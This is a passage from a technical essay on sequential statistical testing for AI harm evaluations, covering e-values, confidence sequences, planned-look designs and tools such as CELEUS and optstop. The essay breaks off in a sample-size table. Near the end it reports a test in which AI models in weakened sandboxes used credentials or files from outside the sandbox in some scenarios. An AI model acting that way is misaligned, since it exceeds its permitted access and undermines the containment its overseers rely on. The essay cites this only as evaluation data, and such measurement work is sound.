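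Because the true rate is unknown beforehand, an evaluator can split the starting money between several bets, which is called the method of mixtures. If half goes on 2% and half on 5%, total wealth is the average of what each bet would have produced with all the money, and it is still a test supermartingale. Three harms in 20 prompts then give a wealth of 34, compared with 62 from betting everything on 5%, and 18 harms in 1,000 give 6, compared with 0.00001. The mixture always has at least half the wealth that the better bet would have produced alone. At a true rate of 5%, making up for that loss takes about 17 extra prompts. An evaluator can also spread the money over a continuous range of rates.

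Alternatively, the evaluator can learn the bet from earlier prompts, which is known as the plug-in method. For example, they could bet each time on a rate of

(harms so far + 1) / (prompts so far + 20).

This estimate starts at 5% and then moves toward the observed share of harms. In the 20-prompt campaign, betting with it produces a wealth of about 69, slightly more than the fixed bet. If the estimate falls below 1%, the evaluator has to skip the bet, because betting on a lower rate would make money against safe models, which belong to the null hypothesis. Without the added 1 and 20, an evaluator whose first prompt produced a harm would estimate a rate of 100%, bet everything on another harm, and lose it all at the first clean answer.

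Ramdas and Wang compared several such strategies on simulated data with 500 normally distributed observations per run. The true mean was 0.3 and the null hypothesis was a mean of 0. Over 1,000 runs, the learned bets and the mixture eventually grew at the same exponential rate as a bet on the true mean. All of them did better than a fixed bet on a mean of 0.1.

A more cautious evaluator can choose the bet that grows fastest in the worst case. If they care only about harm rates of 2% or more, this is the bet on 2%. But if the alternative includes every rate above 1%, the worst case is so close to the null that the safest choice is not to bet. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) finds the same problem in tests of whether a difference is small enough to ignore, where the best achievable growth tends to zero as the gap between the two hypotheses closes.

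### When the null has no obvious boundary

In the harm-rate test, a rate of 1% can represent the whole null hypothesis. Many null hypotheses have no single value that can do this. For instance, the hypothesis that two models have the same harm rate includes every possible shared rate.

Universal inference, which Larry Wasserman, Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan introduced in 2019, works for almost any null hypothesis with a likelihood. The evaluator learns the bets from earlier data as before. After each prompt, they divide the probability that these bets assigned to the data so far by the highest probability that any distribution in the null assigns to it. If the null is true, the true distribution cannot fit the data better than the best-fitting distribution in the null, so the ratio never exceeds the wealth from betting against the true distribution and is therefore an e-process.

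Universal inference applies more generally than the ordinary bet but can yield less evidence. With the fixed bet on 5% and 20 clean answers, the best-fitting rate in the null is 0%, which gives the data a probability of 1. The resulting e-value is 0.95^20, or 0.36, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary bet.

*Safe Testing* introduced a more efficient method, the reverse information projection. It finds the weighted average of the distributions in the null hypothesis that is closest to the alternative in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the alternative is true. The ratio of the alternative to this closest distribution is an e-value, and no other e-value has a higher expected logarithm under the alternative. When the alternative is a harm rate of 5%, the closest distribution in "at most 1%" is 1% itself, so the bet in the example is already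 optimal. *E-values for k-Sample Tests With Exponential Families* (2023) applies the method to comparisons of several groups.

The projection can be hard to compute, and the e-values for successive sample sizes do not always form an e-process. In that case, the evaluator can calculate one e-value per batch and multiply the results, but may check the evidence only between batches. When the e-values do form an e-process, it is never smaller than the one from universal inference with the same bets.

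### Why the bet must come first

All these guarantees depend on the evaluator placing each bet before seeing its outcome. Suppose they could wait. They would put everything on a harm when the output was harmful, multiplying their wealth by 100, and everything on a clean answer when it was clean, multiplying it by 1/0.99. At a true harm rate of 1%, the average multiplier would be

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (1/0.99) = 2.

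Expected wealth would double with every prompt. Even 299 clean answers in a row would bring wealth to 20 and so "refute" the claim that the harm rate is at most 1%.

A less obvious version of the same mistake is to finish the campaign, find the harm rate that best fits all the data, and report its likelihood ratio. If the true rate is 1%, this ratio has an expected value of about 4.7 after only ten prompts, so a threshold of 1/α no longer limits false alarms to α.

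Ramdas and Wang point out that ordinary p-values involve the same hindsight. A ticket that pays $20 if the p-value is at most 0.05 is worth at most $1 under the null, provided the buyer chooses 0.05 beforehand. Three harms in 20 prompts give a p-value of 0.001. Winning 1,000 on that result would have required a ticket on 0.001, which nobody bought. The evaluator in the example placed bets in advance and won 62.

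### Continuing another team's campaign

Suppose the first team runs out of funding after ten prompts, with a betting wealth of 18. A second team finds this promising and runs 50 new prompts, betting on a harm rate of 2%. It observes two harms, and its bets turn one dollar into about $2.50. Neither team can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level alone. Multiplying their e-values, as if the second team had bet the first team's winnings, gives 44, which is enough to reject it.

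This practice is called optional continuation. Ramdas and Wang prove that the combined process is still an e-process even if the second team designs its bets after seeing the first team's results. Other teams can add further campaigns in the same way. Combining p-values is much harder here, because the second campaign might not have been run if the first had gone differently.

The second team doesn't need to know why the first one stopped. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this by testing whether a coin is fair after it lands heads seven times in eight tosses. The p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter planned eight tosses, but 0.078 if they planned to continue until they saw five heads in a row. A bet on a 75% chance of heads gives an e-value of 8.5 in both cases.

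Teams can multiply their e-values only if the second team uses new data and the product includes campaigns whose e-values fell below 1. If ten teams test a model and only the three with the largest e-values multiply their results, the product is not a valid e-value. When two teams draw prompts from different pools, the product tests the claim that the harm rate is at most 1% in both, and a rejection does not show which pool exceeds that limit.

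### How an e-value differs from a Bayes factor

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If the null hypothesis is a single distribution, every Bayes factor is also an e-value, and the mixture method is an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

A Bayes factor may not be an e-value when the null hypothesis contains many distributions. A Bayesian who tests "at most 1%" has to put a prior on the rates in this range, and might treat them all as equally likely. The average rate under the null is then 0.5%, so a harm on the first prompt gives a Bayes factor of 0.05/0.005 = 10, and a clean answer gives 0.95/0.995 = 0.955. If the true rate is 1%, the expected value is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.955 = 1.045, which is more than 1, so this Bayes factor is not an e-value.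 The gap between the Bayes factor and the bet in the example grows as harms accumulate. After two harms in ten prompts, the Bayes factor is 53 and the bet gives 18.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, explain that a Bayes factor's expected value under the null is 1 when averaged over the prior, while an e-value's must be at most 1 for every distribution in the null. The average guarantee may be enough for someone who trusts the prior, but a developer who wants to limit false alarms for a model with a rate of exactly 1% needs the guarantee that holds for every distribution.

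Bayesians can also set the threshold by multiplying the prior odds of the null by how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed harm. The threshold of 1/α controls the error rate but does not depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. An evaluator who thinks the model is nine times as likely to meet the limit as to exceed it, and who considers a missed harm three times as bad as a false alarm, would reject the null at a Bayes factor of 3.

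### Why martingales are unavoidable

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove that every admissible anytime-valid test, e-value and confidence sequence must rest on nonnegative martingales, and therefore on betting. A method is admissible if no other method with the same guarantee does at least as well on all data and better on some. Always-valid p-values need a similar process, defined by a condition on its future maximum instead of its expected value.

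Any sequential test of a single distribution with a false-alarm rate of exactly α can be run as a bet that rejects when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α. The wealth after each prompt is the probability under the null hypothesis that the test will eventually reject, given the data so far, divided by α. It starts at 1 and reaches 1/α when the test rejects. It is a martingale because the current probability of an eventual rejection is the average of what it will be after the next prompt. If the null hypothesis contains many distributions, the construction needs a separate martingale for each.

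This applies even to Pocock's group-sequential design, which has planned looks and stricter cut-offs. For a single null distribution, the design is equivalent to a bet that pays 1/α if the z-score crosses the cut-off at any look, and nothing otherwise.

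## Confidence sequences and stopping once an estimate is precise

A betting test assesses a single null hypothesis, such as "the harm rate is at most 1%". Many evaluators want to estimate the harm rate itself and stop once they know it to within a few percentage points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow this, because its guarantee holds only at a sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each prompt, constructed so that the probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least 95%. The evaluator can therefore stop after any prompt, and the current interval will still contain the true rate with probability at least 95%.

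### A betting test for every candidate rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a general way to build a confidence sequence. The evaluator runs a separate betting game against every candidate harm rate from 0% to 100%. Each game starts with one dollar and uses the same outcomes. The evaluator rules out a rate when the wealth in its game reaches 1/α (20 for a 95% sequence), and the remaining rates form the interval.

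This means running a huge number of tests at once, but it needs no correction for multiple testing. The interval misses the true rate only if the game against the true rate reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of this is at most 5%.

For yes/no outcomes, one version needs only the binomial formula. In each game, the evaluator spreads the starting dollar evenly over bets on every rate from 0% to 100%. After n prompts with k harms, the wealth in the game against m is

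W(m) = 1 / [(n + 1) × P(exactly k harms in n prompts at rate m)].

A candidate rate therefore stays in the interval as long as that probability is above 0.05/(n + 1). The earlier campaign had three harms in 20 prompts. A rate of 1% would produce exactly three with probability 0.00096, which is below the cut-off of 0.05/21 ≈ 0.0024, so 1% is excluded. The next table continues this campaign with a harm rate that settles near 5%.

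| Prompts | Harms | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1.4% to 47.1% |
| 100 | 7 | 1.4% to 18.9% |
| 500 | 26 | 2.3% to 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.8% to 8.0% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.3% to 7.1% |

An evaluator who wants an interval less than five points wide could stop shortly after prompt 1,000. A fixed-sample interval would be narrower in every row, but its coverage guarantee would not hold if the evaluator used its width to decide when to stop.

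Once a candidate rate has been excluded, it can stay excluded, even if its game later loses money. The guarantee covers all the intervals at once, so the evaluator can report just the rates that belong to every interval so far. If no rate is left, either this test is among the 5% in which some interval misses the true rate, or an assumption is wrong, for instance because the harm rate changed during the test.

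### Scores between 0 and 1

Many judges give graded scores, such as 0 to 10 for how harmful an answer is. After rescaling, these lie between 0 and 1, and the evaluator wants their mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use a formula called the hedged capital process, in which Xᵢ is the i-th score and ∏ means multiplying over all scores so far:

K⁺(m) = ∏ [1 + λᵢ⁺ (Xᵢ − m)]

K⁻(m) = ∏ [1 − λᵢ⁻ (Xᵢ − m)]

K±(m) = max{θ K⁺(m), (1 − θ) K⁻(m)}

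K⁺ is the wealth from betting that the true mean is above m, and K⁻ is the wealth from betting that it is below. If the mean is exactly m, then Xᵢ − m averages zero, so every factor averages 1 and both bets are fair.

λᵢ⁺ and λᵢ⁻ are the bet sizes, which the evaluator must choose before seeing the i-th score. The earlier bet on a 5% harm rate against 1% has m = 0.01 and λ⁺ = 4.04, so a harm multiplies wealth by 1 + 4.04 × 0.99 = 5, as before. To keep wealth from going negative, λ⁺ must stay below 1/m and λ⁻ below 1/(1 − m).

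The evaluator puts a share θ of the starting dollar, usually half, on the upward bet and the rest on the downward bet. Both bets are needed because a wrong candidate may be too low or too high. Together they would yield the sum of the two fortunes, but the formula uses only the larger one. The larger fortune cannot exceed the sum, so the false-alarm limit still holds. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas chose it because they could prove that the surviving candidates then form a single interval. Using the sum gives a slightly tighter result, but they found the difference negligible.

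For the t-th score they recommend a bet of

λₜ = √[2 ln(2/α) / (σ̂² t ln(t + 1))],

where σ̂² is the variance of the earlier scores, starting from a guess of 1/4. They also cap the bet so that no single score can wipe out more than half, or three quarters, of the wealth. Bets shrink as t grows because the surviving candidates lie closer to the truth and offer less of an edge. They are larger when the scores vary little. At prompt 1,000, λ is about 0.15 for yes/no outcomes with a 5% harm rate, and about 0.33 for graded scores with a standard deviation of 0.1.

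Older intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality use only the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, so they are just as wide when scores vary little as when they vary a lot. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the hedged method did about as well as other methods on fair coin flips and clearly better on skewed, low-variance scores, which are the kind that rare harms produce.

Each score must have the same expected value given everything before it, but the scores don't have to be independent or come from one distribution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the condition on expected values holds exactly when the product formula describes a fair game. They also prove that every test martingale for the problem has this product form, so the only remaining choice is how to bet.

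### Choosing prompts unevenly from a pool

Evaluators often have a fixed pool of prompts and some idea of which ones are risky. Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts includes 100 that are flagged as risky. If 20 of the flagged prompts and nine of the other 900 produce harmful output, the pool's harm rate is 2.9%. An evaluator who draws from the flagged group half the time will see harm in 10.5% of draws on average, which is more than three times the pool's rate.

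Inverse-probability weights correct this. If the pool has N prompts and the evaluator draws a given prompt with probability q, they divide its score by Nq. A harm from the flagged group then counts as 0.2 and a harm from the other group as 1.8. The average weighted score is

0.5 × 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.029,

which is the pool's true rate. It also has about 31% less variance than the score from a uniform draw, so the interval can narrow faster.

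Too much concentration has the opposite effect. If the evaluator draws from the flagged group 95% of the time, a harm from the other group counts as 18. The average is still 2.9%, but the variance is almost six times that of uniform sampling because the estimate depends on rare draws with large weights.

*CELEUS* (2026) combines these weights with guesses about the outputs that no judge has scored yet. A smaller model, called the surrogate, first predicts the score of every output in the pool. Each time the judge scores a new output, the evaluator computes the signal

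S = (earlier scores + predictions for all other outputs) / N + (new score − its prediction) / (Nq).

The first part is a provisional average for the whole pool, and the second corrects it. For example, in a pool of 1,000, for an output picked with probability 1/500 and a prediction of 0.1, the correction adds 0.45 if the output is harmful and subtracts 0.05 if it is clean. When the correction is averaged over every output the evaluator might have picked, the probabilities q cancel, leaving the surrogate's total error divided by N. The signal's expected value is therefore the pool's true average however poor the predictions are. Poor predictions widen the interval but don't invalidate it.

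The evaluator rescales the signal to lie between 0 and 1 and bets on it with the hedged capital formula. The variance is lowest when the evaluator samples more often the outputs on which the surrogate is most mistaken. They can't know which outputs these are, so they estimate them, while giving every remaining output at least 40% of the probability it would have under uniform sampling.

### How many labels this saves

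*CELEUS* reports tests on three benchmarks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and news topics (AG News). The evaluator stopped when the 95% interval was five points wide. Each figure is the median number of scored outputs over six pairs of models and 50 runs.

| Benchmark | Pool size | Standard betting interval | CELEUS signal only | Full CELEUS | Total saving |
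|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

The "CELEUS signal only" column describes a version that has no surrogate and draws uniformly without replacement. This version achieves 62% to 82% of the full method's saving, so an evaluator with no surrogate can get most of the benefit. The full method saves only on judging, because it needs the tested model's answers to the whole pool before it starts. It therefore suits campaigns with expensive human judges but helps little in tests of agents, where generating the output is the main expense.

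In a separate simulation, intervals from an earlier method called Cer-Eval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. Intervals from CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time. Cer-Eval groups the prompts using the same scores from which it computes the interval.

So far, the interval describes the pool. An evaluator who treats the pool as a random sample of what users ask, and wants the harm rate for all such requests, has to allow for the luck involved in drawing the pool. CELEUS reserves part of the error rate, α₂, for this and widens the interval on each side by

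√[ln(2/α₂) / (2N)].

With 1,000 prompts and α₂ = 0.01, the correction is 5.1 percentage points. It depends on the pool size, not on how many outputs the judge has scored, so scoring all 1,000 would not reduce it. An evaluator with this pool could never narrow the interval to five points. In the three benchmarks, the pools were so large that the correction was only about half a point.

For rare harms, this correction is much wider than it needs to be, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst possible variance. In the earlier 1,000-prompt test, 18 harmful outputs gave an ordinary interval of 1.1% to 2.8%, much narrower than any CELEUS could report from the same pool. The evaluator can drop the correction if the claim is only about the pool, as with a fixed set of regression tests. If experts wrote the prompts by hand, the pool is not a random sample of user requests,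 so the evaluator should drop the correction and limit the claim to the pool.

### When uniform sampling does better

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study a similar problem with a different source of predictions. They assume that the evaluator has records of how earlier models answered the same questions and uses them to predict how the new model will do. They choose questions adaptively to maximise the slower of two expected growth rates of wealth, one for the game against each end of the current interval.

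They found that small query probabilities force small bets. If the least likely question has probability h, the upward bet against m can be at most

1 / [m + 1/(Nh)].

Under uniform sampling Nh is 1, so the limit for m = 50% is 0.67. If one question has a hundredth of its uniform probability, the limit drops to 0.01. A single draw of that question could produce a huge weighted score, so the evaluator must keep every bet small enough to survive it, even if that question is never drawn.

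In their simulations with 500 questions, this effect outweighed the advantage that adaptive querying should have had when the evaluator knew the true probability of a correct answer to every question. With the hedged type of bet, the adaptive rule needed many more questions than uniform sampling to reach the same width. A likelihood-ratio bet, based on the reverse information projection, mostly did better than the hedged type, but its performance dropped more when the evaluator had to rely on predictions and the new model did not resemble the old ones.

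Hsu and Shekhar then compared four querying rules in five simulated situations and found that none was best overall, though uniform sampling with the simpler bet was competitive in all five. The work is preliminary and uses only synthetic data, but its findings are consistent with the CELEUS results, where uneven selection reduced the variance of the signal by 27%, 20% and 5% on the three benchmarks. Uniform sampling is a sensible default unless the evaluator has good reason to think that harms cluster in identifiable prompts, and even then every prompt needs a reasonable chance of selection.

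### Stopping on a Bayesian interval

In August 2026, Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, the software package described in *Knowing When to Stop*. Its stopping rule uses a Bayesian credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data, a prior and a model of how the data arise. By default, the rule is to stop when the 97% credible interval is less than five points wide.

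The rule lets an evaluator stop repeating a question once the answers to it are predictable, and stop a whole task once the model's average score on it is known precisely enough. The statistical model for the task assumes that its questions differ in difficulty but have something in common, so it pulls estimates for questions with little data toward the average. A fallback ends the run when the interval has stopped narrowing noticeably, even if it is still wider than the target.

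Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. In each setting, he ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials, with ten answers to each of about 200 questions, and recorded where the rule would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores at those points differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Ten answers per question is a generous design, so the savings would be smaller with a leaner plan.

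Low success rates need more care because a short run with no successes makes the estimate look very precise. When estimated performance falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the original interval has to be less than one percentage point wide. In a simulation with a success rate of 0.65%, the rule without this adjustment stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, while the adjusted rule continued to 910 trials and gave 0.8%.

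That simulation applied the caution to estimates below 10%, but the package's default threshold is 1%. At the default, an estimate of 2.7% would have been too high to trigger the caution, and the run would probably still have stopped at 120 trials. The caution also applies only near zero. If an evaluator scores safe answers as 1, a model with rare harms will have an average score near 1, and the package will add no caution. Safety tests should therefore score harmful outputs as 1.

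Pilditch says the width is a target for precision, not a guarantee of accuracy. In his simulations of the yes/no model, with fixed sample sizes and moderate differences between questions, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time. In another check, all 90 early-stopped intervals for yes/no and continuous scores contained the result of the full run. But the full run used the same questions and answers, so this shows that stopping early changed little, not that either result was correct. A confidence sequence guarantees coverage at every possible stop, but no such guarantee is claimed for optstop.

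### Two views of optional stopping

A Bayesian with a fixed prior reaches the same conclusion whatever the stopping rule, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Bayesians call this the Stopping Rule Principle, and *Knowing When to Stop* relies on it for decisions about whole tasks. The principle does not strictly apply to the package's decisions about single questions, because the prior there depends on the data.

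The principle also implies that posterior odds should stay accurate under early stopping, which a simulation can check. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes one by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. He simulated 40,000 studies, half with a true null hypothesis, and ended each when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among studies with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null, for example, the null should be true 3.5 times as often as the alternative. The simulated frequencies matched the odds despite the early stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) treats this property, called calibration, as a theorem for arbitrary stopping times.

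Rouder's simulation drew a new true effect from the prior for every study under the alternative, and its result depends on this. Suppose an evaluator starts with a flat prior on the harm rate and stops when the 95% credible interval excludes 1%. If the rates of the models they test are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 95% of their final intervals will contain the true rate. But if every model has a rate of exactly 1%, their interval will always exclude the true rate eventually, for the same reason that a running p-value always becomes significant.

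Frequentists want a guarantee that holds whatever the model's true rate is. Bayesians can reply that this guarantee requires wider intervals and more prompts to protect the evaluator against rates that nobody seriously expects. de Heide and Grünwald accept that people can handle optional stopping if their prior expresses beliefs they would bet on. They object to default priors, which researchers choose for convenience. They also acknowledge evidence that a default Bayesian test with early stopping can perform better than ordinary p-value testing by frequentist standards.

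The default prior in optstop is chosen for convenience. It puts about 95% of its weight on success rates between 5% and 95%, so it gives little weight to harm rates as low as 0.5%. Calibration averaged over that prior is therefore weak evidence of calibration for very safe models. A team with results from several earlier versions can set a better prior and may reasonably rely on it for internal decisions. A confidence sequence is easier to defend to a regulator who does not share the developer's prior.

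### Why the estimate is biased even when the interval is valid

A valid interval at the stop does not make the observed success rate a fair estimate. The simplest case is the earlier campaign that ends at its first success, on attempt N, with a reported rate of 1/N. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average report is

p ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* This gives the 4.7% mentioned earlier for an attack that works 1% of the time. For one that works 10% of the time, it gives 26%.

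The confidence sequence from the binomial formula still works for this campaign. Stopping at the first success on attempt 10 gives an estimate of 10% and an interval from 0.05% to 54.5%. If the true rate is 1%, the interval at the stop misses it in about 1% of campaigns, almost all of them campaigns where the first attempt succeeds. The guarantee covers how often the interval contains the true rate, not whether the true rate is equally likely to be above or below the observed rate.

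Shin and colleagues give a general formula for the bias of a stopped average:

bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N].

If high results end a campaign sooner, shorter campaigns tend to have higher averages, so the bias is upward. Setting a maximum length does not remove this bias. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) confirms this for campaigns that stop when the average crosses a boundary. If the red team in the example gives up after 100 failed attempts and reports zero, the average reported rate for an attack that succeeds 1% of the time is still 4.4%.

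Stopping once an estimate is precise can bias the estimated harm rate downward, making a model look safer than it is. When harms are rare, a run with few of them has a narrow interval and tends to stop early, while a run with more harms continues. Suppose an evaluator stops after 100 prompts if none produced harm, and otherwise continues to 1,000. For a model with a true harm rate of 1%, the reported rate averages 0.67%.

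*CELEUS* gives the same warning about its own point estimate, which is unbiased at a fixed sample size but not when the stopping time depends on the data. Some designs allow an exact correction. If a campaign always runs until its r-th success, with r at least 2, then (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, where N is the total number of attempts. If the fifth success comes on attempt 401, the estimate is 1%, whereas dividing 5 by 401 gives 1.25%. With other stopping rules, the evaluator can report the interval as the main result and run a new fixed-size batch of prompts if a decision depends on a single number.

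## What continuous looking costs compared with planned looks

An e-process limits the risk of a false positive at every possible stopping point, including thousands where nobody would stop. An evaluator who plans to check only five times can use a test that covers just those five looks and needs less data.

Suppose a judge gives each output a graded harmfulness score, and the null hypothesis is that the average score is no higher than a set limit. The evaluator can collect at most 100 scores and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. The true average exceeds the limit by 0.3 standard deviations. Koning and van Meer (2025) use these numbers to compare tests in *Anytime Validity is Free*. An ordinary z-test on all 100 scores detects the excess 91% of the time.

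### How planned looks work

A group-sequential design sets the z-score cut-offs so that the chance of crossing at least one of them under the null hypothesis is 5%. The table shows three ways to do this with five looks.

| Scores so far | Pocock cut-off | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off | Error used so far under quadratic spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.12 | 3.92 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 2.12 | 2.77 | 0.8% |
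| 60 | 2.12 | 2.26 | 1.8% |
| 80 | 2.12 | 1.96 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 2.12 | 1.75 | 5.0% |

Pocock's design uses the same cut-off at every look. This makes early stopping fairly easy, but the last test is much stricter than the ordinary one, whose cut-off is 1.64. The second design, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979, uses a cut-off of 1.75 divided by the square root of the share of the data collected so far. Only an extreme result allows stopping at the first look, and the last test is only slightly stricter than the ordinary one.

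In their original form, both designs need equally spaced looks. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, removes this condition. The evaluator chooses a function that sets how much of the 5% they may use in total by the time a given share of the planned data has arrived. With quadratic spending, that amount is 5% times the square of the share. At each look, they calculate the cut-off that uses up exactly the amount that has become available since the previous look. At a first look after 20 scores, 0.2% is available, which gives a cut-off of 2.88. If the evaluator skips that look and first looks after 40 scores, 0.8% is available and the cut-off is 2.41.

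The evaluator can therefore decide on the number and timing of looks as they go, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the results. Adding a look because the z-score has almost reached the cut-off can push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

Alpha spending still requires a planned maximum, because without one the evaluator can't calculate what share of the data has arrived. Strictly, this is the share of information, where information is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. It equals the share of scores if all scores are equally noisy, but not if the evaluator switches to a less reliable judge halfway through.

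### The same problem with four methods

The next table compares these designs with an e-process that bets on an excess of exactly 0.3 standard deviations. The powers of 91% and 79% come from Koning and van Meer, and the other figures are approximate calculations for the same problem.

| Method | Power with at most 100 scores | Maximum needed for 91% power | Average used with that maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
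| Fixed-sample test | 91% | 100 | 100 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 90% | 104 | 72 |
| Pocock, five looks | 85% | 123 | 65 |
| E-process with the right bet | 79% | about 150 | 65 |

With the right bet, the e-process uses a third fewer scores on average than the fixed-sample test, but the evaluator has to be ready to collect up to 50% more than that test requires. The O'Brien–Fleming design achieves most of the same average reduction, and its maximum sample size is only 4% larger than the fixed sample size.

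The averages in the last column apply only when the excess is real. If the model meets the limit, the test usually doesn't stop early, and all four methods use nearly their whole maximum. Continuous looking therefore adds the most testing when a developer's models are mostly safe, unless the developer also has a rule for giving up the search for a problem.

The first column slightly favors the fixed-sample test, which has its 91% power only at score 100 and can't reject before then. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) found the same trade-off in a different kind of test. The anytime-valid versions had less power at any given time, but had it at every time, not only at one chosen beforehand.

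### What Wald's test achieves, and when

Wald's sequential probability ratio test chooses between two precise hypotheses, such as an excess of 0 and an excess of 0.3. It tracks the likelihood ratio and stops at either of two boundaries, rejecting the null hypothesis at the upper one and accepting it at the lower one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations from one distribution, no test with error rates at least as low has a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis.

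Suppose the evaluator in the example allows the same error rates as the fixed-sample test, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 9% chance of missing the excess. Wald's boundaries are then roughly 0.91/0.05 = 18.2 and 0.09/0.95 = 0.095. Wald's test uses about 54 scores on average if the excess is real and about 47 if it is zero, compared with 100 for the fixed-sample test. The bet in the table has no lower boundary, so it keeps running when the model is safe.

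The theorem covers only the two stated hypotheses. If the true excess is halfway between them, Wald's test averages about 76 scores, and individual runs can go on much longer because the test has no maximum length. An evaluator who doesn't know the size of the excess loses much more. Koning and van Meer calculate that an e-process which estimates the excess from the scores as they arrive has only 47% power by score 100, compared with 79% for the bet on the true value. A good prior guess, perhaps from an earlier version of the model, therefore saves many observations.

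### How much wider the intervals are

Confidence sequences have a similar cost. One common version bets on a range of possible means, weighted by a normal distribution around the candidate being tested. If each score has standard deviation σ, the interval after n scores extends on each side of the average by

σ √[(n + ρ) ln((n + ρ) / (ρα²))] / n.

The evaluator sets ρ beforehand, which determines the sample size n at which the sequence is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. With α = 5% and ρ = 120, this is around n = 1,000. The ratio (n + ρ)/ρ inside the logarithm widens the sequence to account for not knowing the true mean.

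| Scores collected | Width compared with a fixed-sample interval | Fixed sample size with the same width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.94 times | 26 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 times | 417 |
| 10,000 | 1.66 times | 3,640 |
| 100,000 | 1.82 times | 30,200 |

Even at its best, this sequence needs 2.4 times as many scores as a fixed-sample interval to reach the same width. Guessing the eventual sample size wrong raises that ratio. It's safer to guess low, because a sequence tuned for 1,000 scores has a lower ratio at 10,000 scores than at 100.

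In the earlier campaign with a 5% harm rate, the untuned confidence sequence was 5.2 percentage points wide at prompt 1,000. An ordinary confidence interval gets that narrow after about 300 prompts.

### Spotify's simulations

The most useful published comparison comes from online experimentation. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* simulated A/B tests with 500 users in each group, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations and a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%. A fixed-sample test would detect this difference about 94% of the time. The table gives the power of the sequential methods over 100,000 simulated experiments.

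| Method | 14 looks | 56 looks | Look after every pair of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, correct maximum | 90% | 89% | not run |
| Group-sequential, planned maximum 50% too high | 83% | 82% | not run |
| Always-valid, tuned to the correct maximum | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| Always-valid, tuned to a fiftieth of it | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| Bonferroni | 75% | 62% | 40% |

The group-sequential rows use quadratic spending. The Bonferroni method runs an ordinary test at each look, with α divided by the number of looks. It is crude, but with 14 looks it slightly outperformed the always-valid tests. Those tests had a real false-alarm rate of only 1% to 2%, which explains much of their lower power. They guard against false alarms at looks that never happen and in data beyond user 500 that never arrives.

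The group-sequential design performs worse when the planned maximum number of users is wrong. With cubic spending, which reserves even more of the 5% for the end, power fell from about 93% to 72% when the planned maximum was 50% too high. Planning for too few users raised the false-alarm rate to 7% or 8%. A badly tuned always-valid test also loses power, but its false-alarm rate does not rise.

Spotify uses group-sequential tests on its own platform, where data arrive in daily batches, and the simulation resembles that setting. Every simulated experiment had a fixed maximum sample size, and the measurements were normal with known variance. Spotify acknowledges that results could differ for heavily skewed data, such as scores for rare harms. I expect the ranking to hold in a test with a known maximum sample size, but the size of the gaps may change.

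### A small gap and a large one

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Each scenario put a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the model can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

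Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the two newer models really differ. If each model gets its own independent scenarios and the reported rates are the true ones, a fixed-sample test with 80% power needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 122,000

scenarios per model. The next table gives approximate figures for the alternatives, all with 80% power and a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%.

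| Design | Maximum per model | Average per model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample test | 122,000 | 122,000 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 125,000 | 99,000 |
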